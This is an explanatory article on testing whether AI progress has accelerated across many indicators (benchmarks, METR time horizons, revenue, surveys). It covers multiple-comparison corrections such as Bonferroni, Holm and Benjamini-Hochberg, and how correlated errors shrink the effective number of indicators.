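# Judging whether AI progress is accelerating from many indicators at once

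## AI progress indicators and what it means for them to accelerate

Dozens of numerical series, called indicators here, now track the progress of artificial intelligence. They include scores on standard tests, indices that merge many tests, the revenue of AI companies, the price of computing power and surveys of the people who build the models. Since 2024, several organisations have reported that one or another indicator has begun to climb faster than before. Judging whether AI progress as a whole has sped up is harder, because the series are short and noisy, many of them draw on the same models and tests, and among so many, a few will seem to speed up by chance.

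Most of the claims discussed here come from three organisations. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on trends in AI. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what new models can do. Anthropic develops the Claude models and has published a good deal of data about its own work.

### The indicators in use

The oldest kind of indicator is the score on a single benchmark, a fixed set of problems whose answers are marked automatically. On SWE-bench, for instance, a model receives the code of a real software project and a real bug report, and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Models soon get close to full marks on a benchmark, and its score then has little room to show further progress. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic) reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly full marks in two years. *Measuring AI Ability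 to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) adds that designers often pick problems because current models fail at them, which skews any comparison with people.

Each benchmark stays useful for only a short time, so an index combines many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, fitted from its results on many benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), built largely on internal benchmarks.

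METR's time horizon measures AI models against the time humans take to complete tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the typical time of those who succeed as the length of the task. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model itself works. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so this indicator, too, is nearing the limit of what it can measure.

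Other indicators come from markets. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, favours revenue because it is the hardest to game, since customers have to pay. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The rental price of AI chips is a less direct signal, which should rise if each chip can do more valuable work. After years of falling by about 30% a year, it had just risen by 30% in four months when Todd wrote. The quantity of computing power is an indicator of inputs to AI rather than its outputs, and its growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023.

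The last group of indicators comes from inside the companies. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines rather than their value. Kwa (2026) notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job, so an eightfold increase in code does not imply the same increase in research.

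Staff surveys are an attempt to measure AI's effect on research directly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that the Mythos Preview model let people produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. A single poll also can't show acceleration, because it measures the effect at only one point in time. In a METR (2026) survey that covered several dates, respondents put the effect of AI on the value of their work at 1.3-fold for March 2025 (from memory), twofold for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5-fold for March 2027. Taken at face value, those answers describe a slower rise in the coming year than in the past one.

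### A change of slope, on a stated scale

An indicator accelerates when it gains more per year than it used to, so it can grow fast without accelerating. We can model an indicator as a straight line with slope *b* before some break date and slope *b* + *d* after it. No change means *d* = 0, and acceleration means *d* > 0. The slope ratio, (*b* + *d*)/*b*, measures the size of the change, so a ratio of 2 means progress is twice as fast. For example, Epoch AI looked in September 2026 at the ECI's frontier, the models that set a new best score when they came out. It found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year for the earlier kind, a ratio of about 2.3.

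A one-off jump does not count as acceleration under this definition. If an index gains 6 points a year, jumps by an extra 5 with a single release, and then goes on gaining 6 a year, its slope is the same as before. But the year of the jump will show a gain of 11, and a single line drawn through the whole period will be steeper than 6 points a year.

The scale matters as much as the break date. For example, a hypothetical model family could have a time horizon that starts at 10 minutes and doubles every six months.

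| Month | Horizon (minutes) | Gain in minutes | Base-2 logarithm | Gain in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 3.32 | – |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 4.32 | 1 |
| 12 | 40 | 20 | 5.32 | 1 |
| 18 | 80 | 40 | 6.32 | 1 |
| 24 | 160 | 80 | 7.32 | 1 |

Measured in minutes, the gain is 30 in the first year and 120 in the second, for a slope ratio of 4. Measured in logarithms, the gain is exactly two doublings each year, for a slope ratio of 1. The same data therefore show a sharp acceleration when plotted in minutes and none when plotted in logarithms.

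METR uses the logarithmic scale because an exponential curve fitted the record from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes did. On this scale, "no change" means a constant doubling time, and acceleration means a shorter one. Anthropic claims such an acceleration, saying that the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. That is an increase from 1.7 doublings a year to 3, a slope ratio of 1.75. The underlying estimates vary more than these round figures suggest. With its newer set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the older tasks, the figure since 2023 was 165 days. METR acknowledges that much of the apparent speed depends on which tasks are in the set.

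Gains in percentage scores can grow and then shrink even when a model's underlying ability improves at a steady rate. If the model's chance of solving a problem follows the usual S-shaped curve, its successive scores might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains grow from 7 points to 23, then shrink back to 7. An analyst who looked only at the first half would see acceleration and one who looked only at the second would see a plateau, but both patterns come from the shape of the scale.

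Some definitions don't use these scales. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. METR defined the term with some care but still saw signs that participants had interpreted it in different ways.

### Telling a real change from noise

Even with the scale settled, a measured slope is only an estimate, because a different sample of model releases or test questions would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error is the typical size of that variation.

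The null hypothesis is the claim an analyst tries to reject, in this case that the slope is constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a single straight line through the data from 2023 onward as its null. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of getting an estimate at least as far from it as the one observed. A one-sided p-value counts only increases in slope, which makes sense when testing for acceleration.

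Suppose an index gained 6 points a year before a break date chosen in advance, and 9 points a year after it. The change is 3. If its standard error is 1.5, the estimate lies two standard errors above zero, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.023. If the standard error is 2.5, the same change of 3 has a p-value of about 0.12. (Both figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve.)

The analyst also needs a cut-off, called the significance level and usually set at 0.05, and reports an acceleration when the p-value falls below it. If the slope has not changed, that report is a false alarm. For a single test, the significance level is the false alarm rate, so a test at 0.05 will report an acceleration one time in twenty when the slope has not changed. Calculating the probability that the slope is unchanged also requires knowing how plausible an acceleration was before the data came in, so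 a p-value of 0.023 does *not* mean that this probability is 2.3%.

Power is the probability of detecting a real acceleration. In the example, a true rise of 3 points a year would pass the 0.05 cut-off about 64% of the time with a standard error of 1.5, but only about 33% of the time with a standard error of 2.5. Failing to find acceleration in a noisy series is therefore only weak evidence against it. Epoch AI found no sign of acceleration in one of four measures, WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and Epoch AI names limited power as one possible reason for the result.

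Epoch AI fitted eight curve shapes to each measure and compared how well each predicted later data, rather than relying on p-values. It describes its method for judging between curves that performed about equally well as approximate, not a formal test. The vocabulary of statistical testing still applies, because a curve with a bend can predict best by luck.

The remaining term is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. The correlation that matters here is between the errors in two indicators, not between the indicators themselves, which will correlate strongly if both rise over time. If luck has pushed the estimated speed-up too high on one indicator, it has often pushed the other too high as well, because one unusually strong release lifts many benchmarks at once. Kwa and colleagues faced this problem within a single indicator, and gave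 less weight to large families of similar tasks because results within a family are correlated. In a more extreme case, Todd compares Mythos's standing on two indices, the ECI and the AECI. The ECI figure was an outside estimate obtained by rescaling Anthropic's own AECI data, so the two indices together provide barely more information than one.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

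Suppose analysts test ten indicators for acceleration and get one-sided p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034, 0.048, 0.11, 0.24, 0.41, 0.63 and 0.88. Five of the ten are below 0.05. What can they conclude?

Someone testing ten indicators for acceleration might want to know whether any of them has accelerated. The null hypothesis is then that none has, and one very convincing indicator is enough to reject it. They might instead want to know which ones have accelerated. That requires a verdict on each indicator and some control over how many verdicts are wrong, and an indicator with a p-value of 0.048 may not deserve the same treatment as one with a p-value of 0.003. Or they might want to know whether AI progress in general has accelerated, which depends on whether the typical indicator has accelerated and whether the ten are a fair sample of what people mean by AI progress.

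The answers can differ. If one series accelerates sharply and nine stay flat, at least one indicator has accelerated, but progress in general probably has not. If ten series each show a modest rise with a p-value near 0.1, no single series can be listed as accelerating, yet together they could be good evidence of a general speed-up, provided that they do not all reflect the same few releases.

Real data show the same split. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes of slope in about twenty public records of discovery. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. The widely used program cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, though METR found this hard to measure. Records of algorithmic improvement showed no clear change, and the chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, its average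 since 2013. Some kinds of discovery have plainly accelerated, and METR can say roughly which, but the results can't honestly be reduced to a single figure for "discovery".

Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that accelerated in its analysis are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and where companies have focused their training. Work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

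### Speed and cause

Even strong evidence that an indicator is accelerating does not show why. Total revenue across AI companies, for example, can accelerate when no company's growth rate has changed. Todd observes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose, with invented starting points, that one company begins with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another begins with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 11 to 45 to 222.5 to about 1,429, so it grows 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold. The total accelerates even on a logarithmic scale because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of it each year.

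On the AECI, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training compute. Models might also have begun to pick up general skills that carry over to longer tasks, or AI might have been making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd doubted the last explanation because research also needs compute, so a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity, which Todd considered the more realistic figure, would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. Testing the slope cannot show which explanation is right. Epoch AI has the same difficulty with the break it found in 2024, because longer computation during answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months.

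According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for dramatic acceleration, one on the speed of progress and one on its cause. Progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more compute or other inputs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when METR assessed the company in autumn 2026, it also estimated the two separately, putting the pace at about double and giving a more tentative estimate of AI's share in it.

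## Correcting for the number of indicators tested

An analyst who tests one indicator at the 5% level runs a 5% risk of a false alarm if its slope has not changed. Someone who tests ten runs that risk ten times. If none of the ten has accelerated and their errors are independent, each p-value stays above 0.05 with probability 0.95, and all ten stay above it with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, about 0.60. The chance of at least one false alarm is the remaining 40%. For *m* independent tests at level *a*, the chance is

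1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*

which comes to 64% for 20 indicators and 87% for 40. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, where the "family" is the set of tests an analyst considers together. The average number of false alarms also grows with the family, from half of one among ten indicators to two among forty. So if somebody who watches forty AI indicators announces that two of them have sped up, that is about what chance alone would produce.

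### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten indicators, a p-value has to be 0.005 or lower to count as significant, instead of 0.05. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Each indicator that has not accelerated has at most a 0.005 chance of passing, and there are at most ten of them, so the family-wise error rate is at most 0.05. This holds however many of the indicators have really accelerated, and it does not require independent errors. When the errors are independent and nothing has accelerated, the family-wise error rate is 4.9%, so the correction is only slightly stricter than it needs to be.

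Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that an analyst can get more out of the same guarantee by going one step at a time:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/10. If it is larger than that, stop and flag nothing.
3. If it passes, flag that indicator and compare the next p-value with 0.05/9, the one after with 0.05/8, and so on.
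4. Stop at the first failure.

The family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% even though the cut-offs become less strict. Suppose that *k* of the ten indicators are unchanged. Until the first false alarm, the analyst has flagged only real accelerations, so all *k* unchanged indicators are still among those remaining and the cut-off is at most 0.05/*k*. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of those *k* p-values to be 0.05/*k* or lower, and by Boole's inequality the chance of that is at most 0.05.

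The gain from the stepwise test can be considerable when some effects are very strong, because those effects are detected first and the remaining tests then face easier cut-offs. Holm worked through a case with ten independent tests, four with no effect, four with an enormous effect and two with a moderate one. Bonferroni detected both moderate effects 44% of the time, and the stepwise test 57%. Holm concluded that the stepwise test should be used wherever people would normally use Bonferroni.

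### Controlling the share of false alarms

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that analysts often don't need so strict a guarantee. They had in mind a medical trial that compares two treatments on many outcomes. The verdict that the new treatment is better can survive one mistaken claim among several correct ones. They proposed to control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged indicators. (The share counts as zero when the analyst flags nothing.)

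In their procedure, the analyst chooses an FDR level *q* and again sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The cut-off for the p-value at rank *i* is *i* × *q*/*m*. The analyst finds the largest *i* for which the p-value is at or below its cut-off, then flags the indicators at ranks 1 through *i*, including any whose p-values are above their own cut-offs.

The rule can be justified roughly as follows. If an analyst flags every indicator with a p-value at or below some cut-off *t*, chance should produce at most *m* × *t* false alarms on average. Dividing that by the number of indicators flagged gives an estimate of the share of flags that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure picks the cut-off that flags the most indicators while keeping this estimate at or below *q*. This is not yet a proof, because the analyst picks *t* after seeing the data.

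Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests by induction, but there is a shorter route. Take one unchanged indicator and hold all the other p-values fixed. Let *K* be the number of indicators the analyst would flag if this one's p-value were zero. The indicator then passes exactly when its real p-value is at or below *Kq*/*m*, and whenever it passes, the total number flagged is *K*. Since its error is independent of the others, its p-value is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so it passes with probability *Kq*/*m*. When it does, it makes up 1/*K* of the flagged set. The two *K*s cancel, and on average the indicator adds *q*/*m* to the false share. If *m*₀ of the indicators are unchanged, the FDR is *m*₀*q*/*m*, which is at most *q*. (Correlated errors break the step about where the p-value lands, and the guarantee then needs a different justification.)

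If half the indicators have accelerated, an analyst who runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 10% gets an FDR of 5%. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) describes a procedure that uses some of this slack. It never flags fewer indicators than the original and sometimes flags more.

Controlling the FDR gives a weaker guarantee than controlling the family-wise rate. If nothing has accelerated, every flagged indicator is a false alarm and the two rates are equal. Once some indicators have accelerated, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure no longer limits the chance of at least one false alarm to *q*. That may be fine for forming a general picture of AI progress from many indicators, but it would be a poor fit for a rule that triggers an action with serious downsides as soon as any one of ten indicators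 is flagged, because a single false alarm would trigger the action.

### The three corrections on one set of numbers

The ten p-values introduced earlier are invented examples. The table compares each one with its cut-offs. The Bonferroni cut-off is 0.005 in every row. The last column shows the lowest FDR level at which the analyst would flag the indicator. Here, that level is ten times the p-value divided by its rank.

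| Rank | p-value | Holm, 5% | Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | Lowest FDR level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 9.6% |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.06 | 18.3% |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.07 | 34.3% |
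| 8 | 0.41 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 51.3% |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 88.0% |

Bonferroni, Holm, and Benjamini-Hochberg at an FDR of 5% all flag the same single indicator. Holm flags no more because the second-smallest p-value, 0.012, is too large for its second cut-off. At an FDR of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg flags five indicators.

The number of flagged indicators jumps from one to five when the FDR level doubles from 5% to 10% because the second to fifth indicators all fall in the narrow band between the two sets of cut-offs. As the last column shows, they are flagged one by one as the level rises from 6% to 9.6%. At a cut-off of 0.05, ten unchanged indicators would produce 0.5 false alarms on average. Five indicators pass that cut-off, so the estimated false share is 0.5/5, or 10%, which is just acceptable at an FDR level of 10% but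 twice the limit at 5%. Bonferroni and Holm would still flag only one indicator at 10%.

The same can happen with real data. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their method with 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. The Bonferroni correction at 5% flagged three differences. Their procedure flagged those three and a fourth, a reduction in deaths. Goeman's reanalysis flagged nine at an FDR of 10%.

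Because the results are this sensitive to the level, an analyst has to fix it before looking at them. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a scientist who is disappointed to get only two discoveries at 5% and moves to 10%, which voids the guarantee. If no indicator has accelerated and the tests are independent, an analyst willing to make that move has a 10% chance of a false alarm, even if the published result is labelled 5%. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) argues that this is likely to happen in any field with more than one standard threshold. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) describes some newer methods that let researchers pick the level afterwards under certain conditions.

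The FDR is also an average over many uses of the procedure. In a single use that flags five indicators, the share of false flags can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, point out that this share can be far from the average when there are few tests or the tests are strongly correlated. They suggest that it may then make more sense to limit the chance that the share exceeds a set ceiling.

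### Which indicators count

All these corrections require knowing the number of tests. For AI indicators, this is often the hardest number to determine, and the conclusion depends on it. The smallest p-value in the example set, 0.003, is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 16 indicators but not for 17.

The published indicators are the easiest family to count, but using them can be badly misleading. Suppose an analyst watched all ten indicators and published only the five with p-values below 0.05. For a family of five, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-offs at an FDR of 5% are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and all five indicators pass. Whenever someone has already removed every p-value above 0.05, all the rest will pass, because the last cut-off always equals the full 5% level.

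A reader who suspects such a filter but doesn't know how many indicators were tested can divide each published p-value by 0.05. If only p-values below 0.05 are published, those from indicators that haven't accelerated are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05, so the division restores the usual range of 0 to 1. The five published p-values become 0.06, 0.24, 0.42, 0.68 and 0.96, which look like chance. But if the reader knows that the analyst tracked only ten indicators, the same five are good evidence that something has accelerated, since chance alone would put an average of only 0.5 of them below 0.05. Five out of a hundred would be unremarkable because that is the average number expected by chance.

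This filtering can happen without anyone hiding results. People have little to write about when a benchmark stays on its old trend, but they share charts that bend upward. Someone who follows AI through such charts sees some of the indicators that accelerated and doesn't know how many didn't. It is therefore useful that Epoch AI reported the one measure of its four that showed no acceleration, and that METR listed its flat records of discovery next to the steep ones.

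METR looked at about twenty records, so if it had tested each at the 5% level, it should have expected about one false alarm by chance. Its most dramatic example, the rise in reported cURL security flaws from 9 in 2025 to 36 in the first half of 2026, is too large to dismiss this way. If the rate had been constant, about 15 of those 45 reports should have fallen in the later period, and the chance of 36 or more would be below one in a billion if reports arrived independently. They probably don't, since one person with a new tool can file a batch of them, but the margin is so wide that multiplying the p-value by twenty to correct for the number of records hardly matters.

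A second candidate for the family is every indicator the analyst was watching, published or not. An organisation can count these from its own records, but outsiders usually can't. The widest candidate is every indicator that someone would have cited had it moved. That seems the right family for a commentator who says "AI is accelerating" and then points to whichever series bent most sharply, but no list of those indicators exists. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, accepts that when nobody planned the tests, it may be impossible to determine how many there were and to correct for them meaningfully.

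A reader who doesn't know how many AI indicators people would have cited can still calculate how large the family would have to be before the result failed. Under Bonferroni at 5%, that size is 0.05 divided by the p-value, which is about 17 indicators for a p-value of 0.003 but only about 4 for 0.012. People would surely have cited more than four, so a p-value of 0.012 would not survive the correction.

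Critics of correction object to this vagueness. If the family can include all the tests in a paper, they ask, why not all the tests in a researcher's career? According to *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021), researchers define the family differently in genomics studies than in studies with a single outcome, even when the experimental design is identical. Frane replies that the choice is somewhat subjective but not arbitrary, like the choice of a sample size. For AI indicators, the family depends largely on how the claim is worded. A company that names one index in advance and later reports that it accelerated has a family of one test. MPOG (2025), a research network of anaesthesia departments, similarly suggests that researchers with several outcomes may want to choose a primary one instead of adjusting the p-values.

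The family also grows as new benchmarks appear. If ten more indicators joined the example set, all with p-values above 0.10, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would flag one indicator instead of five, and the analyst would have to withdraw four announced accelerations. Robertson and colleagues review "online" methods, which give a final verdict on each test as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow. The simplest is to spend the 5% in shrinking portions, such as 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on, but later tests then have almost no power. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, lets the analyst earn some of the budget back. For example, an analyst might start with 0.05 and stake 0.01 on each test. If the first benchmark shows nothing, the balance falls to 0.04. If the next one passes its cut-off of just under 0.01, the balance rises to 0.09, which allows more tests. Foster and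 Stine's version controls only a close relative of the FDR, but later procedures such as LORD control the FDR itself. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, an improved form of LORD usually had much more power than plain spending, though substantially less than Benjamini-Hochberg applied to all the results at once. The strongest guarantees assume independent tests, which is doubtful for benchmarks that score the same models.

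### Whether to correct at all

Correcting makes real accelerations harder to detect. In the earlier example, a true rise of 3 points a year with a standard error of 1.5 passed a single test at 5% about 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction lowers this to 28% in a family of 10, 21% in a family of 20 and 15% in a family of 40. The loss matters most to someone who wants to know *which* indicators have accelerated. If all ten indicators in a family of 10 had accelerated by this amount, with independent errors, the analyst would still flag at least one 96% of the time, but fewer than three on average.

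Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) recovers some of the statistical power lost to the Bonferroni correction. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, with 32 real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of them and their FDR procedure detected 65%.

To deal with the loss of power, Frane suggests collecting a larger sample or holding back the claim until a stronger study confirms it. This suits clinical trials better than AI trends. Restoring power to 64% in a family of ten would require reducing the standard error from 1.5 to about 1.0. Analysts can't commission more frontier models to do this, so they would mostly have to wait for new releases. A government deciding how to respond to a possible acceleration may not want to wait that long.

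Some researchers reject correction on principle. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that it rests on a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the first explanation for everything in the data. He thought this undermined the basic premise of empirical research, that nature follows regular laws. Correction also makes scientists miss real effects, and Rothman did not want them to penalise themselves for exploring leads that might turn out wrong. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, argued that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests researchers ran. He recommended that they simply describe which tests they did and why.

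The guarantees of Bonferroni and Holm hold for any mixture of changed and unchanged indicators, so the point about the universal null does not describe them correctly. Frane notes that, without a correction, two unchanged indicators nearly double the error rate, from 5% to 9.75%. The worry about lost leads is also mistaken, because failing to flag an indicator is different from declaring it flat. Hemerik (2026) writes in *Multiple Testing* that an analyst who does not reject a hypothesis makes no claim at all. The indicator with a p-value of 0.012 is still worth watching even though Bonferroni does not flag it.

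Perneger's complaint is harder to dismiss, because it does seem odd that testing chip prices should weaken the evidence about a coding benchmark. Arguably it shouldn't if the analyst had always meant to look at that benchmark. But if the analyst picked the benchmark because it had the smallest of forty p-values, a p-value that ignores the other 39 tests overstates the evidence.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) raise a different objection in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. They doubt that effects are ever exactly zero, so they care little about the false alarms that classical corrections prevent. They worry more about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size. This applies to AI trends too, since it would be surprising if any indicator's slope stayed exactly constant. But the objection is somewhat weaker against one-sided tests, because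 slopes can also fall, and reporting an acceleration when the slope has fallen is the kind of directional error they want to avoid.

In place of correction, they recommend a multilevel model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate toward the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the simplest case,

pooled estimate = average + *w* × (own estimate − average)

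where *w* is the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slope changes average 1 point a year across a group of benchmarks, that the true changes have a standard deviation of 1, and that each estimate has a standard error of 1.5. Then *w* is 1/(1 + 2.25), about 0.31. A benchmark with an estimated rise of 4 points comes down to 1.9, and one with an estimated rise of 0.5 goes up to 0.85. Bonferroni would leave both estimates alone and just demand stronger evidence.

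Gelman and colleagues tested this on simulated data modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true differences between schools were small compared with the noise. They compared every pair of schools in 1,000 simulations. With uncorrected classical tests, at least one difference was significant in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. Of the significant differences, 63% had the right sign with the classical tests and 89% with the multilevel model.

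So partial pooling can serve as a correction and also improve the estimates. But it requires comparable effects, meaning that the analyst has no prior reason to expect one to be larger than another. Gelman and colleagues say that pooling is natural when every estimate measures the same phenomenon, and takes more effort when the outcomes come from disparate domains. A dozen coding benchmarks on a common scale might be comparable enough. Revenue, chip rental prices and a staff survey don't obviously belong in one distribution, and pulling them toward a shared average would need a much more elaborate model. Gelman and colleagues also concede that a classical correction may be reasonable when the true effects are known to be tiny. Their example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which had a p-value of 0.015 but was one of about 20 possible comparisons.

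The two camps disagree less than it seems, because partial pooling and Bonferroni both need the full list of indicators. Gelman (2017) sees no need for significance levels or family-wise error rates, but insists on analysing all the comparisons in one model rather than picking out two or three. A multilevel model that contains only the trackers that moved would pull each estimate toward an average that is too high.

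## How correlation between indicators changes the error rates

The 40% chance of a false alarm among ten indicators was calculated by assuming that the errors in the ten estimates were independent. For AI indicators, they almost certainly are not. The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees still hold when errors are correlated, but false alarms tend to occur together, and a long list of indicators provides much less evidence than its length suggests.

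### Why the indicators move together

Most benchmarks score the same few dozen models, so one strong release just after a suspected break date raises many estimated slopes together. Companies also adopt each other's training methods, so a new technique can raise the scores of several companies' models within months.

Some indicators include others. Epoch AI's description of its benchmark data implies that the ECI includes METR's time horizon, so analysts who cite both are partly citing the same measurements twice.

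The choice of benchmarks adds to the correlation between indicators. Evaluators keep running a benchmark only while it separates current models, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks no longer did. The benchmarks still in use therefore suit the same generation of models and probably respond to the same kinds of improvement.

### Shared trends and shared errors

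Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But these are correlations between levels, and the shared rise over time inflates them. Suppose two indicators each gain 10 points a year for three years, with noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points. Their levels will have a correlation of about 0.95 even if the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. Epoch AI warns of this effect, which arises because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

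The false alarm rate depends on the correlation between the errors in the indicators' estimated slope changes. Each estimate is a weighted sum of an indicator's scores, and the weights depend only on the models' release dates. The error in the estimate is the same weighted sum of the scores' departures from the indicator's own trend. If two benchmarks score the same models, they have the same weights. The correlation between their errors then equals the correlation between their departures from trend, as long as the departures are independent from one model to the next. If the benchmarks share only some models, the errors are less correlated.

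The relevant correlation is the one that remains after removing each benchmark's trend. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated it for five well-known benchmarks and 19 models. The average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten pairs stayed positive, although 19 models is a small sample. Krakauer removed a straight line from each benchmark, so a real acceleration shared by all five would remain in the departures from that line and inflate the figure. The examples below use a round 0.6. Revenue and chip prices probably share less of their error with benchmarks than benchmarks share with each other.

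### How many indicators the set is worth

Suppose an analyst averages the estimated slope changes of *m* indicators. Each estimate has variance *s*², and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the sum is *m* variances plus *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *rs*² each. Dividing by *m*² gives

variance of the average = (*s*²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With *n* independent indicators the variance would be *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of indicators:

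*n* = *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Ten indicators with errors correlated at *r* = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent indicators. Forty count as 40/24.4, which is also about 1.6. Adding more indicators cannot raise this effective number above 1/*r*, or about 1.67. If each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points a year, as in the earlier example, the average of ten has a standard error of 1.20 and the average of forty has one of 1.17. If the errors were independent, the average of ten would have a standard error of 0.47.

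Adding one indicator whose errors are unrelated to those of the ten benchmarks raises the effective number from 1.56 to 1.86, while adding thirty more benchmarks raises it only to 1.64.

Geneticists have a similar problem because neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so tests on them give similar results. Their methods use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one independent pattern in the data, and the eigenvalues add up to *m*, the number of indicators. Ten unrelated indicators have ten eigenvalues of 1. If every pair of the ten has a correlation of *r* = 0.6, there is one eigenvalue of 6.4, for the pattern in which they all move together, and nine of 0.4.

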